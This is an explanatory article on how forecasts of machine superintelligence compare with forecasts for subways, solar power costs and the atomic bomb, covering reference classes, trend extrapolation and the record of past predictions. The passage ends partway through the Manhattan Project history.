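# Forecasts of machine superintelligence compared with forecasts for other long-range technology projects

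## What a technology forecast can rest on

Machine superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers, company heads and governments forecast whether one will appear, and in what year. People make similar forecasts about other long-range projects, such as nuclear fusion power stations, quantum computers large enough to break today's encryption, and probes to other stars.

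A long-range technology forecast can rest on a law of physics, a working example, a measurable goal, a trend in some quantity, the record of finished projects, or the judgement of an expert. Two forecasts that predict the same year can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on which of these they rest on.

### Feasibility, timelines and plans

A forecast about a future technology often combines claims that need separate evidence. A feasibility claim is that people can build the technology, with no date attached. A timeline is an estimate of when someone will build it, and is most useful as a probability distribution over years, with some probability for "never". A plan is a sequence of funded steps, with costs and dates, that its owners expect to lead to the goal. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) sorted predictions about artificial intelligence in much this way in *The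 errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They treated a plan as a conditional prediction that if someone carries out these steps, they will succeed.

When a city plans a subway line, nobody doubts that engineers can build it, because such lines already run all over the world. The opening date and the cost are harder to predict. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, found that cost forecasts for rail projects were off by an average of 44.7 per cent after adjusting for inflation, and that they had not improved over the seventy years for which data existed. Britain's Treasury concluded in 2003 that people who appraise large public projects tend to be too optimistic, and it told them to adjust their estimates of duration as well as cost. So a mayor who announces that the line will open in six years is guessing, even if the engineering is sound. The city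 may also get its subway even if her plan fails, for example, if the contractor goes bankrupt, a new council redraws the route, and another firm finishes the job.

The probability that somebody builds a technology by a given year equals the probability that it is feasible, multiplied by the probability of success by that year if it is feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives 90 per cent to feasibility and 30 per cent to success by 2050 if the technology is feasible. Her probability for 2050 is then 27 per cent, and proof of feasibility would raise it only to 30 per cent. This is why even very strong arguments about what physics allows often do little to change a forecast of when a technology will be built. A plan's chance of success by a given year sets a minimum for the overall probability, because somebody may reach the goal by a route that nobody has yet written down.

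People can agree that a technology is feasible and still disagree by thousands of years about when it will arrive. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, said he expected a machine to improve itself into a superintelligence in the next one to ten decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied, in an exchange that MIRI later reprinted, that such machines were compatible with the laws of physics and that he could find no objection to them in principle. But he put the time scale at "a few thousand years", and more knowledge of physics would not have brought the two estimates closer.

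### How a definition moves a date

Forecasters of superintelligence usually also forecast an earlier stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. The term has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in current use. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". One definition from expert surveys is a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) must match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is much harder. "Transformative AI" is defined without comparison to people, as AI that changes the economy or society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution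 did.

Superintelligence has the same problem. One survey, quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, asked AI researchers about a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". A system that met this standard but was hopeless at the remaining professions would not meet a definition that requires surpassing humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Forecasters who expect the same progress in AI can give different dates because they define the goal differently. Suppose there are ten kinds of work, and AI reaches human level at six of them by 2030, at three more by 2040, and at the last in 2075. A forecaster who foresees all of this should answer 2030 if the definition requires "most" work, 2040 if it requires nine tenths, and 2075 if it requires everything. Real progress in AI is similarly uneven, and Sarma and colleagues point out that a system ahead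 of humans in 80 per cent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date moved by 69 years when the question changed from "high-level machine intelligence" to "full automation of labor".

A date also depends on which event the forecaster means. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the lag for AI may be shorter, but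 some lag is likely, and forecasters should specify whether their date marks the start or the end of that lag.

### Six questions for any project

The same questions apply to a subway, a fusion reactor and a superintelligent machine:

1. Does established theory permit it?
2. Is there an existence proof, that is, a working instance, natural or artificial?
3. Is there a measurable threshold at which the goal counts as reached?
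4. Does anybody know a route to it?
5. Is there a trend to extend, or a reference class of similar past cases?
6. How have earlier dates for it fared?

Theory and existence proofs bear on whether a technology is feasible, and trends, reference classes and past dates bear on when it will arrive. A plan for building it needs a known route. Every forecast needs a defined threshold, because without one nobody can tell whether the forecast came true.

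Theory gives a forecast its firmest support when it shows that something is impossible. The conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, including those that nobody has thought of yet. When theory allows a technology, it shows only that no known law stands in the way. Even proofs of impossibility need careful reading. Armstrong and colleagues discuss an argument by Bruce Edmonds, who used a set of mathematical results called the "no free lunch" theorems to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. A machine could still outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet, and forecasts of superintelligence claim no more than that. Where no theorem applies, a failure to see how something could work is weak evidence against it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), though sceptical of early dates, calls it a terrible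 error to assume that no path exists because one cannot personally imagine it. It is also an error to assume that the way is clear because one cannot think of an obstacle.

An existence proof removes most of the doubt about whether a technology is possible. Birds were an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight long before anyone had a workable theory of wings. But they proved only that flight was possible for something with the weight and muscles of a bird. They didn't establish whether people could do it with wood and an engine, or carry three hundred passengers.

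A threshold can be a speed, a cost per unit or an error rate, as long as people who disagree about the forecast would agree on the measurement. Many forecasts lack such a threshold. Armstrong and colleagues mention a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, where readers have to search the paper to find out what would count as one. Forecasting platforms, the websites that collect probabilities from large numbers of people, need criteria that a judge can check, but for AGI this means a target narrower than the general idea. Because a narrower target is easier to meet, Sarma and colleagues think the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

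Armstrong and colleagues divide the work on the route to a technology into "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that effort and money will complete, and managers can often estimate it quite well. Insight requires somebody to have a new idea first. The difference is one of degree, and most large projects need some of each. An example from mathematics shows how badly people can predict insight. By a later account that MIRI cites, David Hilbert, one of the best mathematicians of his time, told an audience in the early 1920s that all of them would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that a certain number is transcendental. He had the order backwards. The transcendence proof came within a few years, Fermat's theorem took until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

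Trend extrapolation, which continues a measured series into the future, can succeed without explaining what causes the trend. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. MIRI sets two conditions for using a trend to date a technology: progress on the measure must be regular enough to extend, and some level of the measure must robustly imply that the technology has arrived. A trend can stay regular for forty years without meeting the second condition. Armstrong and colleagues add another check, asking whether the pattern would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They find that Moore's law does well on this check, at least if industrial civilisation continues. They are more critical of Robin Hanson's method, which dates the next great transformation of human life from the timing of earlier ones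 such as farming and industry, because a different climate or a Europe short of coal could have changed those dates considerably.

Finally, a forecast can rest on the record of earlier predicted dates. If forecasters have real information, the gap between the year in which they make a forecast and the year they name should shrink by roughly a year every year. If the gap stays at thirty years for half a century, the latest date deserves little weight. The machine may still be feasible, and may arrive even after people have promised it too early five times. The record can also mislead, because people who expect a technology soon are more likely to publish a date than people who expect it late or never.

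### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives an x per cent probability happen about x per cent of the time. To check, one counts how many of her 70 per cent forecasts came true; it should be about seven in ten. A single outcome proves very little, because an event she gave 30 per cent can happen even if her forecast was right.

Well-calibrated forecasts can also be useless. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster also gives high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to those that do not.

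Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, whose advice MIRI quotes, recommend that people who forecast the distant future give explicit numbers and have somebody score them over long periods, because forecasters need that feedback to learn. This advice is hard to follow for long technology projects. Studies of expert judgement summarised by Armstrong and colleagues find that experts do well on repetitive tasks that break down into parts and give feedback, and poorly on unique tasks that give none. Building the first machine of a new kind is a unique task. No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true, and Sarma and colleagues warn that someone with a good record on short, well-specified questions may still do badly on long, vague ones. Scoring people on nearer milestones is the obvious substitute, but it helps only to the extent that the skill carries over, which nobody can yet measure for AGI.

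### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recounts that after about a year he asked each member to write down how long the draft would still take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40 per cent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and completed the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

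The team had taken what Kahneman and Amos Tversky later called the inside view. They reasoned from the details of their own project, including the chapters already written and those to come. Fox's second answer was an outside view, based on what happened in similar cases rather than on the project's details. He knew about both the project and the similar cases but had not connected them until somebody asked. Kahneman says that the close match between Fox's second answer and the eight years the project eventually took was a fluke and should not count as evidence for the method.

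The systematic version is reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a set of comparable past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. Her own estimate then moves towards the average of the class, and her range of uncertainty widens to match. In symbols:

estimate = class average + w × (inside guess − class average)

Here w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger where inside guesses have predicted well in the past. If the average for Fox's successful teams is 8.5 years, the inside guess is 2 years, and w is given an invented value of 0.2, the estimate is 7.2 years. The average leaves out the 40 per cent of teams that never finished, so the full forecast is about a 60 per cent chance of finishing and, in that case, a little over seven years.

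Flyvbjerg attributes the inside view's errors in one direction to optimism, which is honest self-deception, and to strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters skew the numbers to win approval over rival projects. If poor data were to blame, he argues, forecasts would be too high about as often as too low and would improve as the data improved, but transport forecasts do neither. An outside view avoids both problems because it doesn't rely on promoters' expectations. Subway planners can readily use one because Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi compiled a distribution of outcomes for subways in Britain, described in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013). The paper warns that planners who ignore this distribution will probably grossly underestimate costs unless they have reason to think they are much better forecasters than their colleagues.

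### The choice of reference class

All this assumes that the forecaster has found the right class, a step that *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes as "both art and science". Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. According to Hajek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), it arises because the same event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Hajek argues that the problem affects versions of every leading theory of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, although some philosophers had seen it as a defect only of the theory that equates probability with frequency.

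The choice of reference class makes only a modest difference to a subway forecast. Flyvbjerg found that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 per cent for rail and 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and an underground railway is arguably both. An estimate of £1 billion would become a final bill of about £1.45 billion using the rail figure, or about £1.34 billion using the other. Either figure is a useful warning, and with enough finished projects, researchers could find out which features of a subway are associated with higher costs.

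When a machine has no precedent, the forecast can depend entirely on which technologies it is grouped with. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, grouped AI with computer hardware, where many quantities have grown exponentially, and inferred that AI would develop exponentially too. Another forecaster could group AI with technologies that their inventors promised decades too soon, and get a late date or none. Both would be taking an outside view, but their choice of group would have determined the answer. Armstrong and colleagues observe that forecasters rarely justify such groupings beyond a general appeal to similarity, and often do not notice that they are making them.

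Flyvbjerg requires a reference class broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison. He concedes that this is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that an outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. For superintelligence, the two requirements conflict. No earlier machine has exceeded humans at virtually everything, so a class limited to such machines is empty, and any class broad enough to have members will include cases whose relevance is disputed.

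## How earlier long-range technology forecasts turned out

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reviewed the existing studies of how accurate technology forecasts of ten years or more had been. He also commissioned a new study, and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

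Many old forecasts are too vague to grade as right or wrong. One 1964 forecast was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that was good only at chess would count. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so the grade depends on the answer. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check (it had about 6.1 billion). But even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Reviewers checking a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

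Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Most wrote "likely" or "possibly", which different people use for very different probabilities, or didn't indicate how confident they were.

A third problem is that nobody knows how hard the questions were. A forecaster can get a perfect score by making only easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. To tell whether a good score reflects skill or easy questions, one needs a baseline, such as the guesses of educated non-experts at the time or a straight continuation of the previous trend. Old forecasting exercises almost never recorded one. Most organisers also did not plan to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

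Philip Tetlock's study of political experts avoids most of these faults. He asked precise questions with fixed answers, so he could compare the experts with random guessing. Some questions were about events 25 years ahead, but when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and his "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. People often cite them to show that expert accuracy falls toward chance after five years, but Muehlhauser found that the measured decline was smaller than that claim had led him to assume. Tetlock's questions concerned elections, economic growth and defence budgets, so it's unclear how well his results apply to forecasts of inventions.

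### What the graded lists show

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, graded the whole list. He asked eight experts from a range of scientific fields to score each forecast independently on a five-point scale, and counted a forecast as right if its average score reached the second-highest grade, "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". About 45 per cent of the forecasts did. Those that scored best included the pervasive use of computers in business and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

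Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field.

Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than the 45 per cent success rate warranted. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2017) considers whether they meant that so many would come true, and finds support in a second, shorter list of "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 83 per cent, so each item on the main list should have had a higher probability than that, and at least 83 of the hundred should have come true. He also points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we cannot tell whether 45 per cent is better or worse than an informed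 reader would have managed. One of the five grades was "not yet", so some forecasts counted as failures may have been right about feasibility and wrong only about the date.

Military forecasts from the 1990s did better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, as a fully tested system, a product on sale or equipment in use. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the average score was 0.76. The 38 forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65, a split Albright also found.

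The figure of 0.76 probably overstates the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to grade, and they did not count important technologies that all five sources had missed. Some of the predictions were also quite safe. One was that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions, and air forces had been dropping laser-guided bombs since the Vietnam War. Other choices worked against the forecasters. Kott and Perconti graded the predictions about two years before the deadline and removed caveats, so that "possible if the research succeeds" became "will be available".

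The military study contrasts its result with that of a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39 per cent of shorter ones. Much of the gap between the two studies may come from how they scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 passed if the event came between 2004 and 2016. The military study counted a forecast as correct if the technology arrived at any time before the deadline. If scoring does explain the gap, forecasters are fairly good at predicting which technologies will arrive but poor at predicting when.

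Kott and Perconti also describe a rare forecasting exercise with a usable baseline. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but 18 questions are too few to show how much.

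### The argument over the futurists

Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, presents scores for the nonfiction predictions of three famous science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. Most of the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov got about half of his right, including a 1964 prediction that people would be able to read documents and look at photographs on telephone screens. Heinlein got about 35 per cent right, and his successes were not very impressive. Clarke was right about as often as Asimov, but his correct predictions were less surprising. Karnofsky thinks this is a decent record for detailed predictions about the distant future. He adds that comparing these predictions with current AI forecasts is in many ways unfair, because the writers put much less work into theirs.

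The blogger Dan Luu disagrees. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists rather than choosing them himself. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he found their record "overall quite bad" and counts this as evidence against present-day attempts to plan around predictions of the distant future. His selection method is sounder, because three celebrated writers are a tiny sample and may be celebrated partly for their good guesses. But both reviews lack a baseline. Getting half of one's predictions right is excellent if they were bold but poor if they were obvious, and people who already know what happened are bad at judging which they were.

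### Moore's law and Wright's law

Albright thought the computing forecasts succeeded because computers and communications equipment had been getting cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, and forecasters could extend those trends. No similar trend existed for human hibernation. Kott and Perconti found the same pattern but thought the reasons for it "far from obvious". *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a later review of predictions by MIT's *Technology Review*, judged the predictions poor and blamed the magazine's probable focus on scientific breakthroughs. It recommended looking instead for technologies whose measured performance was already improving fast.

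Albright worked out his explanation after the results were known. Other researchers have since tested trends directly, mostly using two simple rules. The first is a general form of Moore's law, under which the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. The second is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft in 1936. It links cost to experience instead of time, so unit cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20, unit cost falls to 80 per cent of its present level when total production doubles, and to 64 per cent when it doubles again.

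The two rules often give the same forecast. Suppose total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent. The cost then falls by about 11 per cent a year, and nobody can tell from the data which rule explains the fall. The difference matters to governments because, if Wright's law describes a real cause, they can make a technology cheaper sooner by buying more of it. But falling costs may also cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when its price falls.

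Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, from computer memory to beer. For each past year, they fitted each rule using only the data available by then and compared its forecasts with what happened next, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A more elaborate rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. They also found that the costs of information technology fall much faster than those of other products, but that many other products follow the same kind of curve.

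### How large an error to expect

A trend forecast is much more useful if it comes with a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked one out by treating cost as a random walk with drift. In this model the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

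The shocks do not cancel out. If a shortage of materials makes solar panels 10 per cent dearer this year, the model expects them to remain 10 per cent above the old path. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging past yearly changes and then extends it. Her forecast can go wrong because new shocks pile up, and because a short history gives her a poor estimate of the drift. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past yearly changes she has, and τ the number of years ahead she is looking, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is roughly:

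K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from the new shocks and the second from the error in the drift. The second grows with the square of τ, so it dominates when the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

For solar panels K is about 0.15, so the price typically ends a year about 15 per cent above or below where the trend would have put it. Suppose a forecaster has 15 years of data and looks 10 years ahead. The term in brackets is 10 + 100/15, or 16.7. Multiplying by 0.15² gives 0.375, whose square root is 0.61. This is the error in the logarithm of the price, and it corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in the price itself. If panels cost $100 today and the drift is 10 per cent a year, the central forecast is $37, with about a two-thirds chance that the true price will be between $20 and $68. For a forecast 30 years ahead, the factor is about 4.

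Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. When they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. In the example, the correction widens the factor from 1.8 to about 2.3, and the likely range becomes $16 to $83. They also found that at horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend predicted.

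The tests cover a favourable group of technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly flat after inflation, and only a select group improves steadily. A forecaster therefore has to know that the technology belongs to that group. The technology must also already be in production, so that it has a price history.

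### Solar power

The price of solar panels has fallen further than almost any other in the energy industry. Farmer and Lafond put it at $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 money) and 82 cents in 2013. They expected it to keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, and gave a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Energy experts expected solar costs to fall much more slowly than they did. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 cost projections for 2010 to 2020 from nine teams whose models inform international climate policy. On average, the projections had costs falling by 2.6 per cent a year, and none had them falling by as much as 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over the decade, that amounted to a fall of four fifths, compared with about a quarter in the average projection.

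Many of these models used Wright's law, but the modellers added limits, such as a minimum cost for solar power and a maximum speed at which countries could install it. Real costs repeatedly fell below those minimums, and Way and colleagues say they know of no evidence for them. The modellers could reply that they never meant their projections as forecasts. They were also better at projecting the costs of mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

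The simple trend also underestimated the fall in costs, but by much less. At 10 per cent a year, costs would have fallen to about 37 per cent of their 2010 level by 2020, but they fell to about 20 per cent. That is at the edge of the two-thirds range in the example above, so a miss of this size is unremarkable. The comparison is rough because the 10 per cent trend is for panels alone, while the actual fall of 15 per cent a year is for solar power as a whole. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues had forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, within a range of 3 to 12 cents. Their range for 2030 was 0.4 to 11 cents, which is too wide to be much use for planning a power station.

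These successful results are not independent confirmations, because J. Doyne Farmer is an author of all the trend studies and they draw on overlapping data. Tests of Wright's law also usually use information that a real forecaster would not have. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) worked out error margins for Wright's law and tested them on 51 products, but they supplied the true figures for later production. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess how many solar panels the world would buy.

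Papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that both expert forecasts and forecasting methods still have flaws. *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent findings that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts for electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water, can differ considerably even when everyone agrees how much each doubling of production cuts the cost. This is because one forecaster may count worldwide production while another treats each region or design separately, and both choices are defensible.

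New technologies have too little history for their costs to be forecast from their own record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes an alternative that Sievert and colleagues proposed in 2024. Because experts predict costs badly, the researchers instead ask them how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit must be adapted to its site, and then use the record of older technologies with similar ratings. In tests on wind and two kinds of solar power, the predicted ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. This is a form of reference class forecasting, and it works only if the new technology shares measurable features with older ones.

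### From a cost to an ability

A cost trend can be reliable even when nobody knows which inventions will keep it going. Way and colleagues make this point about solar power, whose cost fell steadily through many separate improvements. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) notes that extrapolation becomes harder if the forces behind a trend change substantially.

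For solar power, the cost is most of what a forecaster needs to know. A kilowatt-hour from a solar panel does the same work as one from a coal plant, so the rival's price gives her a natural threshold. Farmer and Lafond show that if solar power starts at three times the price of a competitor whose costs stay flat, and falls by 10 per cent a year, it becomes the cheaper of the two after about 11 years. (Storage for the night and for cloudy days costs extra.)

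Computing has no such way to convert price into use. In 1967 a good trend forecast could have given the approximate cost of a calculation in 2000. Kahn and Wiener had to use their judgement to predict what people would do with such cheap calculations, and they were right about offices but wrong about many other things. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on its author's reading of many old predictions, similarly suggests that futurists in general have been fairly good at predicting what will become feasible, too optimistic about dates, and poor at foreseeing long-term social effects.

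The price of a transistor fell by roughly 40 per cent a year for decades, one of the steadiest and fastest trends on record. Even with a perfect forecast of that price, nobody could have worked out the year a computer would beat the world chess champion, because that also depended on how many calculations good chess requires and on who would write the program. Forecasters who extend trends in AI performance need similar extra knowledge to turn a future score into a date for a new ability.

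## The atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the human genome

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project were three of the largest technical programmes of the twentieth century. They built the atomic bomb, landed people on the Moon and sequenced human DNA. Good records survive of what scientists knew when governments committed the money, and of what nobody yet knew how to do.

### From "moonshine" to a chain reaction

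In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get useful energy from atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists had recently begun to split nuclei by firing protons at them with accelerators. Nearly all the protons missed, so the accelerators used far more energy than the reactions gave off. Rutherford limited his remark to "the means at present at our disposal", and he was right that those means could not produce useful energy.

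The remark irritated Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London. By his own account, he was pondering it on a walk that autumn when he thought of a chain reaction. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever one struck it, the first reaction could cause two more, then four, then eight, without any accelerator. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. He did not know which element would behave this way, and the examples he worked out would have failed, so a reader at the time would have had good reasons to dismiss the patent.

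The missing element was uranium. In late 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and they named the process fission. According to *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026), each fission releases nearly a hundred million times as much energy as burning a molecule of paper.

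Nobody yet knew whether fission also released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilard recalls in *Reminiscences* that Enrico Fermi had thought of the possibility himself by early 1939, but called it "remote". Fermi had just moved from Italy to Columbia University in New York. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

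### Critical mass

A neutron released inside a lump of uranium either strikes another nucleus or escapes through the surface. Doubling the lump's radius multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which the neutrons gained from fission balance those lost. A chain reaction dies out in a smaller lump and grows in a larger one.

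Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which splits easily. Most of the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons. People who considered a bomb in 1939 thought it would need several tons of natural uranium. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, asked instead how much nearly pure uranium-235 a bomb would need.

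Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated that a neutron in uranium travels an average of 2.6 centimetres before it hits a nucleus. Their theory gave a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that radius is about the size of a golf ball and weighs about 600 grams at the density they assumed, 15 grams per cubic centimetre. They also estimated that each generation of neutrons would last less than three billionths of a second. Eighty doublings, enough to split every atom in half a kilogram of uranium, would therefore take about a fifth of a millionth of a second, too fast for the metal to fly apart first.

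The true critical mass is about 46 kilograms, 77 times Frisch and Peierls's figure. Cameron Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, traces the error to the fission cross-section, the effective target size of a nucleus for a neutron. Nobody had measured it for uranium-235 and fast neutrons, so Frisch and Peierls had to guess. Their value was about eight times too high, according to Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*. A larger cross-section means that neutrons travel a shorter distance between collisions, so the calculated critical sphere was too small. The real sphere has four times the radius they calculated and therefore 64 times the volume, and uranium metal is also denser than they assumed.

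Even so, their main conclusion was correct. An aircraft can carry 46 kilograms almost as easily as 600 grams, so either figure made a bomb practical, when people had thought it would be too heavy to deliver. Reed's earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), calls the analysis "fundamentally sound".

The error mattered much more for planning. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, it would take fifteen months to produce 46 kilograms, rather than six days to produce 600 grams. They admitted that they knew too little about large chemical plants to estimate the cost, yet wrote that it was ["certainly not prohibitive"]. It was prohibitive for Britain, however. Nagamiya explains that German bombing and a shortage of money made large separation plants impractical there, and that the British came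 to rely on American industry.

Later estimates of the critical mass, which Mark Chadwick collected, moved up and down for three years:

| Date | Who made the estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee (Britain) | 9 kg "most likely", 43 kg "pessimistic" |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 kg |
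| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, at Los Alamos | 60 kg |
| Today | Modern calculation | 46 kg |

In October 1941 the British physicist James Chadwick told American visitors that pure uranium-235, if they could get it, had a 99 per cent chance of exploding. The National Academy's committee called the prediction "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". The scientists were nearly certain that a bomb was feasible, but the committee's estimate of the critical mass spanned a factor of fifty, from 2 to 100 kilograms.

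### The pile, the gun and the implosion bomb

The American government increased its spending in steps as the evidence improved. Its first grant, in October 1939, was $6,000 for uranium and graphite. The Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942, after the confident British and American reviews, and eventually cost about $2 billion.

Four months later, on 2 December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1, contained about 42 tonnes of natural uranium set among about 330 tonnes of graphite. The graphite slowed the neutrons down, which makes them much better at splitting uranium-235, and cadmium rods absorbed neutrons to keep the reaction under control. The pile showed how to make plutonium, a second bomb fuel, because uranium-238 turns into plutonium after it absorbs a neutron. It did not show that a bomb would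 work, since a bomb needs fast neutrons and almost pure fuel.

The project pursued both uranium-235 and plutonium because they had different weaknesses. The physics of uranium-235 was mostly settled, and the hard part was separating enough of it. The physics and chemistry of plutonium were largely guesswork, because by 1942 chemists had purified only about two millionths of a gram.

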